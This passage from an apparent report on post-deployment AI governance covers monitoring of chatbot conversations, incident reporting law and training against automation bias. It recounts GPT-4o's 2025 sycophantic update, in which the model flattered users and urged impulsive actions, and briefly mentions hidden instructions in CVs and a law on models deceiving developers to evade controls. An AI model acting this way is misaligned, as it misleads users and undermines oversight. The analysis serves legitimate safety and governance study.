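People tell chatbots things they would not tell another person, and many do not expect anyone to read their chats. The woman in Florida thought of Claude as a diary. A former member of OpenAI's review team, whom the Pulitzer Center calls Sarah, said she used to feel that she read people's diaries for a living.

People other than safety reviewers also read conversations. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) used leaked documents to show that people read ChatGPT prompts, some of them sensitive, to help improve OpenAI's models. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the EU's top court ruled in 2025 that the company collecting personal data must inform users. Preventing a murder is a much stronger reason to read someone's messages than improving a product, so a company that wants users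 to accept safety review should explain the two practices separately.

Monitoring can also drive away people who would benefit from talking. A man who fears he might hurt someone could stop describing his thoughts to a chatbot that might report him, and so miss its advice to get help. He could also move to a chatbot that nobody monitors. But if companies promised never to read conversations, they could not act on warnings like the one they had before Tumbler Ridge.

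Much of the disagreement is about how likely violence must be before a company should tell the police. The answer depends on the harm done by a needless report and the harm prevented by a justified one. If *C* is the harm of a needless report and *B* is the average harm that a justified report prevents, reporting does more good than harm when the probability that the user is dangerous is higher than

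*C* ÷ (*B* + *C*)

Suppose a needless police visit does 1 unit of harm and a justified one prevents 20 units on average. The company should then report users who have more than a 1 in 21 chance, or about 5%, of being dangerous. If the police can rarely prevent the violence, so that a justified visit prevents only 2 units on average, the threshold rises to about 33%. A classifier can't determine these values, because they depend partly on how bad someone thinks it is to frighten an innocent person with a police visit.

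OpenAI has not published a numerical threshold, and its October post does not define the "warning signs" that make ChatGPT more cautious. Harrison Dupré criticised the April post for saying too little about how OpenAI assesses dangerous users. Earlier research by Klyman, which Rao and colleagues cite, found that developers across the industry also disclosed little about how they respond to violations, or whether users receive reasons and can appeal.

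Companies have good reasons to keep some details secret, but they could still publish figures about results. If a company published the phrases its software looks for, attackers would avoid them. A rigid rule could also miss people like the Tumbler Ridge shooter, and OpenAI says it keeps its criteria flexible because users may not reveal a target or a date. Neither problem would arise if a company published how many flags its staff reviewed, how long the reviews took, how many bans it reversed on appeal and how many police reports proved unfounded. It could also state in general terms what level of risk leads to a report, so that users would know what they were agreeing to.

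### Six kinds of monitoring

Developers need to watch for more than violence and abuse. In their March 2026 report for NIST, AI 800-4, Rao and colleagues divide monitoring into six categories. The examples in the last column apply these categories to the ranking tool.

| Category | What the developer checks | Problem it could find |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Scores become less accurate after a model update |
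| Operational | Whether the service runs consistently | The tool skips applications when it is busy |
| Human factors | How people and the system interact | Recruiters stop opening low-scoring applications |
| Security | Whether the system is open to attack or misuse | Applicants hide instructions in CVs |
| Compliance | Whether the system and its use follow laws and rules | A customer ranks its own staff against the contract |
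| Large-scale impacts | Wider effects on people | Parents do worse at every chain that uses the tool |

To create these categories, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reviewed 87 papers and held three online workshops in April and May 2025. The workshops had 33 government experts, 26 outside experts and 157 participants from a wider NIST consortium. Two reviewers then sorted the participants' comments and excerpts from the papers by theme. This method is good for collecting problems that practitioners have noticed, but not for measuring how common they are. The smaller workshops were invitation-only, and the organisers worked from notes because they did not record the discussions.

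The participants repeatedly said they lacked standards for monitoring. They were unsure what to measure and what to do when a measurement looked wrong. Some also complained that companies had little incentive to report incidents and that customers might not pay for monitoring.

Human factors had the widest range of specific problems. They also made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the published research, while security made up a larger share of the research. Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may have neglected human factors. Such neglect would matter for harm from authorised use, because someone who trusts a wrong answer does not trigger a security alarm.

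Developers know little about how people change their behaviour as they use a system. They also struggle to find out what users intend, how they see the chatbot, and who they are. A wrong answer about medicine is more dangerous if the user is a child rather than a doctor, but finding out who is asking can intrude on privacy. OpenAI, for example, has a system that predicts users' ages. According to Bot Mutiny, adults wrongly treated as teenagers can prove their age through an outside company, and OpenAI has not said how many people the system misclassifies.

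User feedback can be an unreliable guide to harm. One participant said that people mostly ignore pop-up surveys, or answer them only when they are unhappy. Ratings can also be misleadingly positive. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude's users gave more approval than usual to conversations that risked distorting their beliefs.

Participants also thought that developers underused telemetry, the data that software automatically collects about its own use. The ranking tool could record how long each application stays open before a recruiter rejects it. If half the rejections came within two seconds, the company would have strong evidence that recruiters were rejecting applications without reading them. It would not need to question the recruiters or look at anything they wrote.

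### What monitoring cannot see

A developer cannot monitor an open-weight model that someone has downloaded, because the model runs on that person's computer and sends nothing back. Rao and colleagues quote a participant who called such models "harder to monitor and impossible to retract". After release, the developer depends on public reports and outside researchers to learn about misuse, so it has to do more to assess and prevent misuse before release.

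Developers have a more limited blind spot when a business customer builds a product on their model, because they may see the requests but not the people behind them. Privacy commitments can prevent the customer from sharing more, and some contracts require the developer to delete prompts quickly or not to store them at all. An automatic classifier can still check each request as it arrives, but without stored prompts the developer cannot later reread a conversation or connect it with others.

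The supplier of the ranking tool's language model might see applications and scores without knowing which supermarket sent them. The software company sees which applications recruiters open, but only the supermarket chain knows whom it hired and how they performed. Each could conclude from its own data that nothing was wrong. Employees can create another gap by using personal accounts for work, because their employer may not know which chatbot they use.

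Harm is hardest to detect when it builds up slowly and breaks no rule. Brooks's conversations with ChatGPT lasted almost a month. Adler found that OpenAI's safety tools repeatedly flag the chatbot's messages in the transcript, so software could recognise at least some of what was going wrong. But a review process designed to find users who break rules has no obvious response when the problem is the chatbot's behaviour. Banning Brooks would have punished the person the product was harming. A more suitable response would be to change how the chatbot replies, or to end the conversation and direct the user to other help.

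Some harm does not appear in any single conversation. Rao and colleagues cite Paeth and colleagues, who ask how incident reports could capture harm that is spread over thousands of people and invisible in each case. The ranking tool's treatment of parents is an example.

To find this harm, the company has to compare groups and collect information that ordinary use does not produce. Recruiters rarely learn how a rejected applicant would have performed, so the logs contain no evidence that a rejection was wrong. The supermarket chain could interview a random sample of low-scoring applicants as well as those the tool recommends. If 20 of 100 low-scoring applicants turned out to be suitable, the company could roughly estimate how often low scores are wrong, and a larger sample would show whether the errors affect parents more often. The interviews would take up the chain's time, which is a reason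 to agree on them before it buys the tool.

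## Incident reports, corrections and reassessment

An incident is evidence that a developer's risk assessment was wrong or is out of date. The developer has to stop the harm, find the cause, and then revise the estimate it relied on when it released the product. Laws in the EU and the United States are also beginning to require companies to report the most serious incidents to the authorities.

### From a report to a revised estimate

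Suppose a rejected applicant asks the supermarket chain for the data it holds about her. She learns that the ranking tool scored her 41 and wrote that her last employer had dismissed her, when in fact she had been on parental leave. The chain forwards her complaint to the software company, which takes five steps. The numbers in this example are invented.

1. Record the report. The company notes what the applicant saw, when it happened, which version of the tool was running and what it does not yet know.
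2. Triage it. Staff decide whether the report is credible, how serious the harm is and whether it is continuing. The tool is still ranking people, so they switch off scores for applications that mention leave.
3. Find the causes. The same application scores 78 without the leave. The supplier had updated the language model three months earlier, and nobody had repeated the tests. The recruiter had also rejected the applicant without opening her application.
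4. Correct the fault and the harm. The company returns to the earlier model and asks its customers to reread the affected applications.
5. Revise the estimate. Staff check 200 applications that mention parental leave and find that the updated model misread 24 of them, or 12%. The company had assumed 1%.

If 10,000 applicants a year mention parental leave, the estimate for the updated model rises from 100 misread applications a year to 1,200. The sample is small, so the true figure could plausibly be between about 800 and 1,700. The model has probably misread around 300 applications already. A single complaint could not have shown the scale of the problem, because the error it reported might have been the only one or one of hundreds.

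The company should also ask why its assessment failed. It had listed a supplier update as a scenario, but had no rule requiring staff to test each update before customers received it. Until it has such a rule, it should treat that scenario as much more likely than before.

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways of analysing the causes of incidents: fault tree analysis, and a framework by Ezell and colleagues for incidents involving agents. The framework covers causes in the system itself (such as its training data), in its circumstances (such as hidden instructions or access to a tool) and in errors such as misinterpreting a request. Investigators need technical logs for this, as well as records of who approved a change and which safeguards the company believed it had.

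### When to reassess

A company that waits for incidents before reassessing misuse risk will do so too late, because changes to the product or its users can make an old estimate wrong before anyone complains.

| Trigger | With the ranking tool | What the company should redo |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | The supplier updates the language model | All the tests, including those that seem unrelated to the change |
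| New feature | The tool starts sending rejections without asking | The list of scenarios and the permissions |
| New user group | Store managers who have never seen the manual get accounts | Use-error analysis and user trials |
| Incident | An applicant proves that a remark about her was false | The probability estimate and the search for causes |
| Use that monitoring reveals | A customer ranks its own staff to choose whom to dismiss | The severity estimate and the statement of intended purpose |

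The AI Act has a narrower test for changes to high-risk systems. The amended text from Osborne Clarke defines a "substantial modification" as a change that the provider did not plan for in its original conformity assessment, the check that the system meets the Act's requirements, and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. A company should reassess more readily than this test requires, because it often cannot tell what a change affects until it runs tests. Several small changes can also cause harm together even if each looked harmless alone.

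### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI made that mistake with GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company released an update to the model on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

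The update went through four kinds of check before release.

| Check | Result | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good | Too narrow to catch sycophancy |
| Safety evaluations | Did not stop the release | Mostly about harm by malicious users |
| Trial with a small number of users | People seemed to like the new version | Measured approval, with little information about sycophancy |
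| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt that the behaviour was slightly off | Nobody explicitly named sycophancy |

OpenAI's researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but the release process had no test for sycophancy. The company therefore had to weigh good quantitative results against the unease of a few testers. It released the model on the basis of those results, and later called this "the wrong call". Because people tend to like flattery, a bigger user trial would not have helped. It would have measured more precisely how much people liked the model.

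OpenAI watched early use over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation) to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began returning all users to the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

OpenAI says it noticed the fault through early usage and internal signals, including user feedback. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) gives more of the credit to complaints on social media, where people posted examples of ChatGPT endorsing conspiracy theories or encouraging them to stop taking medicine. The two accounts are compatible, but if OpenAI noticed the fault mainly because of public ridicule, it could easily miss one that attracts less ridicule.

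Afterwards, OpenAI changed its release process. Behavioural problems, including hallucination, deception and personality, can now block a release even when the only evidence is a tester's judgement and the user trials look good. The company promised to add tests for sycophancy, to give hands-on testing more weight, and sometimes to let volunteers try a model first. It had not announced the April update because it expected the effect to be subtle, so it also promised to announce small updates and explain their known limitations.

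OpenAI also revised its view of how people use the product. It had not made deeply personal advice a primary focus, and now said this use would become a more meaningful part of its safety work. In risk terms, more people were exposed to bad personal advice than the company had allowed for.

The new rules address the failure, but it is unclear how many harmless updates they would block, because OpenAI does not say how often its testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be harmless. If testers feel uneasy about every release, letting their unease block a launch would stop nearly everything, and managers would soon overrule it again. OpenAI's account also contains no measurement of sycophancy in either version and no estimate of how many people the update harmed.

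### Reporting serious incidents in the EU

Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority, the regulator that checks products on sale, in the country where the incident happened. An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to one of these results:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious harm to property or the environment
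- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights

The ranking tool is unlikely to injure anyone, but ranking parents lower could breach EU rules against discrimination, so the company may well have to report it.

The provider must report as soon as it finds a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The Act also sets deadlines, which run from when the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident.

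| Incident | Latest report |
|---|---|
| Disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

These limits leave little time to analyse the cause, so the provider may send an incomplete report and finish it later. *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), the draft form, has boxes for initial, follow-up and final reports. It has separate fields for the date of the incident, the date of detection and the date on which the company realised that it had to report. For the ranking tool, these dates could be months apart.

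After reporting an incident, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. If the investigation would alter the system in a way that could obscure the incident's causes, the provider must tell the authorities first. The software company should therefore keep a working copy of the faulty version when replacing it. The authority has seven days to take appropriate measures.

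Article 73 has formally applied since 2 August 2026 but, like Article 72, it should bind nobody in practice until the high-risk rules start, on 2 December 2027 for the ranking tool. The Commission had to issue guidance by August 2025 but published only a draft that September (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). The final version had still not appeared in late July 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. By then, only a limited number of countries had told the Commission whom to contact about AI supervision.

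Makers of the most capable general-purpose models already have a separate duty under Article 55 to report serious incidents and the measures they take in response. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents* records that the Commission adopted a form for these reports on 4 November 2025. The July 2026 amendments did not postpone this duty, according to the National Law Review.

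It is unclear which incidents the existing rules require companies to report. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, argues that the Act may not have required a report that OpenAI submitted. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, thinks an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission has since questioned both OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

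### California and New York

California's law SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. Sidhu and colleagues list the four kinds of incident the law covers:

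- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this causes death or injury
- a catastrophic risk causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk

New York's RAISE Act adopts the same definition. An earlier version would have counted only harm on the scale of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) report that the law takes effect in 2027 and that, as of May 2026, they knew of no other jurisdiction that required AI-specific incident reports.

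California's fourth category covers near misses, since the deception need not have hurt anyone. The EU's definition requires actual harm, so the company has nothing to report if a recruiter spots the tool's false remark in time and invites the applicant anyway. The same fault may still keep the next applicant from getting a job.

Neither state's law would cover the ranking tool. An episode like the GPT-4o update would probably fall outside all these laws unless somebody could link it to a death or another serious harm. Most harm from authorised use is too small or too hard to trace to count as a legal incident. Mengesha and colleagues also point out that the EU's reports go to different bodies and need not be combined or published, and that the American laws do not require publication either. Other companies may therefore learn little from these reports.

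### What incident databases count

Researchers rely mainly on two public databases that collect news about AI incidents.

| | AI Incident Database | OECD AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor |
|---|---|---|
| How entries arrive | Contributors submit reports, mostly news articles, and human editors review them | Software takes clusters of articles from a news platform, and language models classify them |
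| Entries in spring 2026 | 1,460 incidents | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards |
| Harm that did not happen | Near harm counts as an incident | Events that could plausibly lead to an incident count as hazards |
| Main difficulty in counting | One entry can cover hundreds of cases | Articles more than four days apart can turn one event into several entries |

A harm appears in either database only if someone detects it, recognises AI as a cause, records it and reports it. The database must then pick up the report and classify it as within scope. If half of the remaining cases passed each of these six stages, only one in 64 would appear. A teenager's death after months of talking to a chatbot has a good chance of inclusion, while harm from a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes without drawing attention, in a country where English is not spoken, has almost none.

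The number of recorded incidents therefore depends on three quantities:

recorded incidents = uses of the product × harm per use × share of harms recorded

Suppose use triples, each use becomes half as dangerous, and journalists report twice the share of incidents. The number of reported incidents triples (3 × 0.5 × 2 = 3), and a newspaper could report that AI is becoming more dangerous.

Mengesha and colleagues try to separate exposure, meaning the opportunities for harm, from harm itself. They begin with a precise question. For one case, they asked how often chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, when American users sought support for such thoughts. They combined user numbers, OpenAI's estimate of the share of users who may be suicidal, and OpenAI's published test results.

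| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with a harmful or inadequate response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with such a response | 60% | 33% |
| Matching entries in the OECD monitor | 8 | 77 |
| Individual cases left after removing duplicates and general stories | 1 | 3 |

Exposure tripled while harm rose by two-thirds, so harm per conversation fell by nearly half. The researchers label this pattern "mitigating". They would have labelled it "escalating" if harm per conversation had risen along with exposure. The total number of harmful conversations still grew by 1.6 million, so the lower rate does little to help a crisis service that has to deal with the consequences.

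The estimate illustrates the method well but is weak evidence that chatbots became safer. The fall from 60% to 33% comes from OpenAI's tests of its own models on deliberately difficult conversations, and the researchers applied those results to every company's chatbot. If competitors improved less, harm per conversation fell less than estimated. When the researchers allowed for uncertainty in the inputs, their simulation gave a 59% probability to "mitigating", 10% to "escalating" and 32% to no clear answer. The method also failed to classify cyberattacks and deepfake scams, because attackers do not publish how often they try.

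One cannot conclude from a rising incident count that products are becoming more dangerous, or from a flat count that they are safe.

### Evidence on monitoring and response

*Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) used the AI Incident Database to study which legal duties leave visible traces when AI systems fail. The study started with 1,365 records and kept 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026. It excluded deliberate misuse, misinformation, scams and copyright disputes, which brings the sample closer to harm from ordinary use. It then compared each incident with nine provisions from the AI Act, NIST's risk framework and the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.

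Software searched the reports for keywords, such as those about recalls or suspensions. It found no evidence of the AI Act's post-market monitoring in 77.1% of incidents. It also found no sign of a formal report for 82.9% of the incidents serious enough to fall under Article 73. Companies acted once the harm was public, and in 57.5% of incidents somebody recalled, suspended or removed the system.

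The study calls missing monitoring "non-compliance" even though the high-risk duties do not yet apply in practice, so the term does not mean that companies broke the law. A company may also monitor its product carefully without any journalist mentioning it. The results describe what the public can see, which still matters to a victim who wants to know whether anyone investigated.

The study's most striking comparison is less reliable. Companies detected 24 of the 480 incidents through their own monitoring. Of these, 87.5% counted as at least partly compliant with the AI Act's monitoring duty, compared with 5.3% of the other 456. Mumtaz and colleagues suggest that internal monitoring may improve compliance, but they warn about the small sample and possible selection bias. Their coding also used how an incident was discovered as evidence of monitoring, so the method partly guarantees the result.

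Sidhu and colleagues examined what 11 AI developers publish about monitoring after release. Eight clearly offer bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding flaws, but only six clearly describe a channel for reporting problems. Bug bounties mainly reward finding security flaws, which do not include harmful advice from a chatbot. About half of the developers have a dedicated process for responding to incidents. The survey covers public documents, so actual practice may be better or worse.

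The same researchers found no widely adopted system for collecting near misses with AI. They also cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Companies depend heavily on people to report even technical failures, which software can detect comparatively well.

### Pooling individual reports

Dai and colleagues propose a system for collecting reports of bad experiences with a single product. Anyone the product affects could submit a report, including people who never used it. The organisation running the system would decide in advance which patterns call for action, and would then look for patterns in the reports.

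Answering complaints one by one can leave their common cause unaddressed. For example, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards complaints to banks, which must respond to each one. Researchers have found worrying patterns in the complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that resulted from them.

Suppose the company receives 300 complaints about the ranking tool in a year, 60 of them from people who took parental leave. People who took leave make up 10,000 of the 200,000 applicants, so their complaint rate is 0.6%, nearly five times the 0.13% rate for everyone else. They may be more likely to complain, but even if they were twice as likely as others to report the same treatment, their rate of bad experiences would still be more than double, which is enough reason to test the tool.

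A developer that runs the reporting system knows when it changed the product and can fix it, but can also ignore the results. An outside body can involve the press or the courts, but it sees little beyond the reports themselves. For the ranking tool, a trade union might collect complaints and the company might supply the dates of updates.

### The comparison with medicine and aviation

The proposal draws on older reporting systems. The US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System is used to detect side effects that people report unusually often after a particular vaccine. During the COVID-19 vaccinations, doctors noticed cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle. Later analysis of the pooled reports helped show that the added risk was concentrated in younger men. Dai and colleagues argue that comparing groups earlier could have revealed this pattern. Aviation has a similar system,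 and its reports contain information that investigators might otherwise never obtain.

AI developers can copy much of this, including using standard forms, collecting near misses, and comparing groups of people and versions of a product. Such a system should work well for a sudden change like the GPT-4o update, because complaints would jump after a known date. Version numbers matter more than they do for a vaccine, since a developer may replace a model before there are enough reports to show a pattern.

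The comparison fails when nobody recognises the harm. A patient with myocarditis has symptoms, a diagnosis and a vaccination date, and a pilot usually knows that another aircraft came too close. An applicant whom the ranking tool marks down receives an ordinary rejection, and the recruiter sees a plausible reason for the low score, so neither sees anything to report.

Sycophancy makes this worse, because the people it affects most may be the most satisfied. A rise in complaints would then come mainly from people who had noticed the flattery and resisted it. Even those who complain may struggle to show a pattern. Around the time of the GPT-4o update, Reddit users described delusions that had developed over weeks of conversation with ChatGPT. Dai and colleagues contrast these cases with the quick withdrawal of the update. The delusions could not be traced to a single date or version, so a rollback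 would not have solved the problem.

Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys and data from the companies where harm is too private or too widely spread for individual reports. More reporting forms will not reveal this kind of harm. For the ranking tool, group comparisons and sample interviews can do so even if nobody has complained. If they show that parents do worse, the company should treat the finding as an incident and begin the five steps, even though no applicant can prove that the tool kept her from getting the job.

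## Training and instructing authorised users

A recruiter who uses the ranking tool should know what a score means, when to doubt it and whom to tell when it looks wrong. The EU's AI Act divides responsibility for this training between the software company and the supermarket chain. There is little evidence that such training prevents errors, and in one trial it made people reject more good advice.

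### Who must prepare whom

Article 4 of the Act requires providers and deployers to support "AI literacy", meaning the skills and knowledge people need to use AI in an informed way and to recognise the harm it can do. The duty covers all AI systems, not only high-risk ones. Each organisation is responsible for its own staff and anyone else who uses AI on its behalf, so the chain must prepare its recruiters, including any it hires through an agency, and the software company must prepare its sales and support staff.

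Legislators softened this duty in July 2026. Organisations previously had to take measures "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy". In the amended text from Osborne Clarke, they must take measures to support the development of AI literacy, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. The measures must suit people's knowledge and the setting, so an authority could still object if the chain did nothing or gave store managers a course for programmers. It would find it harder to object to a suitable course that some recruiters failed to understand.

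The European Commission had proposed going further in November 2025 by replacing the mandatory duty, according to Digital Watch's *AI Act strengthens training rules despite 2025 Digital Omnibus reforms*. AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026) welcomes the duty's survival, though as a learning platform AI Campus has an interest in training.

Three other articles apply only to high-risk systems. The amendments left their wording alone but postponed them along with Article 9.

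| Article | Who acts | Who benefits | What it requires | When it applies to the ranking tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Provider and deployer | Their own staff and others acting for them | Measures that support AI literacy | Already |
| 13 | Provider | Deployer | Clear and complete instructions | December 2027 |
| 14 | Provider | People who oversee the system | A design that lets them understand, override and stop it | December 2027 |
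| 26 | Deployer | People who oversee the system | Competence, training, authority and support | December 2027 |

Under Article 13, the instructions must state how accurate the system is and which known circumstances could create risks under intended use or foreseeable misuse. Where appropriate, they must also state how well the system performs for particular groups. A general warning that AI makes mistakes will not be enough. If the software company knows that its tool misreads parental leave, for example, it should disclose this in the manual.

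Article 14 requires the provider to supply the system in a way that enables the people overseeing it to remain aware of their tendency to over-rely on its output, and to disregard or reverse that output. Article 26 requires the deployer to give these people enough authority. For example, a recruiter who needs a manager's permission to invite a candidate with a low score lacks that authority.

The chain will also have to tell applicants that it uses the tool to help make decisions about them. This matters for reporting because an applicant who does not know about the tool has no reason to question its remarks.

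### What to teach, and to whom

The best source for a training course is the risk assessment, because it records the mistakes people are likely to make. In one scenario, a hurried recruiter rejects everyone who scores below 60 without opening the applications. Each part of the training can address something that contributes to this or makes it worse.

| Topic | What the company knows from its assessment | What the recruiter learns |
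|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Recruiters treat the score as a decision. | The score suggests what to read first. It is not a reason to reject anyone. |
| Typical errors | The tool can mistake parental leave for a dismissal, which pushes good applicants below 60. | Take particular care when a low score comes with a career gap. |
| Checking | False remarks sound as confident as true ones. | Open the application before rejecting it, and find the passage that supports the tool's remark. |
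| Data | A recruiter who doubts a low score might paste in a medical letter to explain a gap. | Do not enter health information or copy applications into another chatbot. |
| Permissions | The tool could email a rejection to everyone below 60. | Let it draft emails, but do not let it send a batch. |
| Reporting | Applicants rarely find out about a false remark. | Send the remark, the application and the date to a named person, who checks similar cases. |

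People in other roles need to learn different things from the same scenario. Store managers who see only the final list need to know that a missing name may reflect an error. The head of recruitment decides how many applications each recruiter handles, so he or she should see how often recruiters reject applications without reading them. The head of recruitment should also know when to suspend the tool and inform the software company. The account administrator should be able to turn off email permissions. At the software company, sales staff need to know which uses they must not promise, and support staff need to recognise a complaint about one false remark as a possible incident.

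The provider also has to be realistic about how much training its customers will give users. *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues, 2026) lists users' knowledge, experience and training among the conditions that the Act's risk-management rules cover. If the provider can expect staff at a busy supermarket to get only a ten-minute introduction, it should not rely on a safeguard that takes two days to teach.

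### Whether training prevents errors

The Pakistani doctors in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* had taken a 20-hour course, which is much longer than most workplace training. It covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate answers critically. The doctors could ignore ChatGPT, but about 70% consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

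Planted errors still lowered their diagnostic scores by 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Only half the cases contained errors, so if scores on the other cases were unaffected, scores on the cases with errors fell by about 28 points.

Twenty hours of training did not fully protect the doctors in this trial from faulty advice. Untrained doctors might have done worse, but the trial included none. To measure the benefit of the course, researchers would have to give the same faulty advice to doctors with and without the training.

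Knowing about AI may also make people overconfident. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, asked 246 people to use ChatGPT to help them solve 20 logic problems from an American law-school admission test. They got 13 right on average, compared with 9.5 in an earlier sample of people who worked without AI. But they thought they had got 16.5 right. People who reported more technical knowledge of AI overestimated their scores more.

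A second study, with 452 people, found the same pattern, even though the researchers paid participants for judging themselves accurately. One of the researchers, Robin Welsch, suggests in Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* that AI literacy may be too technical to help people work well with AI.

However, the link was weak. The correlation was 0.21, so technical knowledge accounted for only about 4% of the variation in overestimation. Participants also rated their own knowledge, and someone who exaggerates what they know about AI may exaggerate their test score for the same reason. The result is a good argument against using a self-rating questionnaire to decide who can work unsupervised, but the study did not train anyone, so it is a poor argument against training.

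### Short lessons

Two school studies tested lessons and reached different results. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025), 36 Estonian students in their last year of school solved eight maths puzzles. ChatGPT's advice was wrong for four of the puzzles. Before starting, a randomly chosen group spent about four minutes reading a text about how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it. The others read only a brief introduction.

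| | Brief introduction | Full lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted wrong advice | 55.9% | 48.7% |
| Ignored correct advice | 19.1% | 36.8% |
| Misjudged the advice, all puzzles | 37.5% | 42.8% |

The first difference could easily be due to chance, but the second was statistically significant. The lesson seems to have made students more suspicious without helping them tell good advice from bad. With only 36 students, the study could have missed a modest benefit. Puppart and Aru also cite two earlier experiments in which short texts reduced over-reliance. In one of them, the text also made people less likely to reject good advice. Those experiments used simulated AI systems, which people may trust differently.

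In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) tested a two-hour workshop for French pupils aged 13 to 15. The pupils practised judging a prompt, evaluating the answer and deciding whether to ask again. Two days later, they solved six science problems with a chatbot. The researchers supplied a prompt for each problem and left important information out of half the prompts.

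Pupils who had attended accepted 51.5% of the incomplete prompts, compared with 66.7% for those who had not. When they accepted one, they asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, about twice as often as the others. They were also better at judging whether answers were correct, and got slightly higher final marks.

This lesson may have worked better than reading a text because it included practice, but it was also much longer. The researchers assigned whole classes by timetable, so the groups may have differed from the start. They also excluded 27 pupils who attended the workshop but missed the test, and 19 who did not complete all six problems, leaving 116. Nobody yet knows whether the effect lasts longer than two days.

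Research in medicine also provides some support for training. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites recent work suggesting that doctors gain more from language models when they also receive AI-literacy training. A course that helps people get more good answers is worthwhile, but the chain would still need to check whether its recruiters accept fewer bad answers after taking it.

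### What happened with phishing training

Employers have much more experience of teaching staff to spot phishing emails, which trick people into opening a harmful link or giving away a password. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, reports an eight-month randomised trial with more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health. The employer sent ten different simulated phishing emails. Employees who clicked the link saw a training page or, in the control group, an error message.

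UC San Diego's *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don't Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams* reports that training reduced the average failure rate by only 2%. Employees who had recently completed their compulsory annual security course did no better than those who had taken it long before.

Most of the training material went unread. Only about 10% of employees failed a typical test, so the other 90% saw no lesson that month. Over half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and fewer than a quarter were completed. Employees who completed interactive exercises were 19% less likely to click on a later link, but they may have been more careful to begin with. Those who completed ordinary web pages of advice did worse afterwards.

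The control group was essential for interpreting these results because the fake emails varied widely in difficulty. Some fooled 1% or 2% of employees and others more than 30%. An employer that sent a difficult email before a course and an easy one afterwards could see a large improvement even if nobody had learned anything. The same could happen if the supermarket chain tested recruiters on subtle errors before training and obvious ones after it.

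The comparison between phishing and AI is imperfect. A phishing email comes from an attacker trying to look genuine, and staff lose little by deleting it. The ranking tool is usually helpful, so a recruiter who learns to distrust all its rankings loses that benefit. Recruiters also use the tool all day, so they have far more chances to practise what they learned or to slip back into old habits.

The chain could run a trial by training recruiters at half its stores, chosen at random, a month before the rest. Completion certificates would show only that people had opened the course, so the chain would compare how often recruiters in the two groups reject applicants without reading their applications, how many planted errors they catch and how often they overrule the AI's correct remarks.

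### Help at the moment of use

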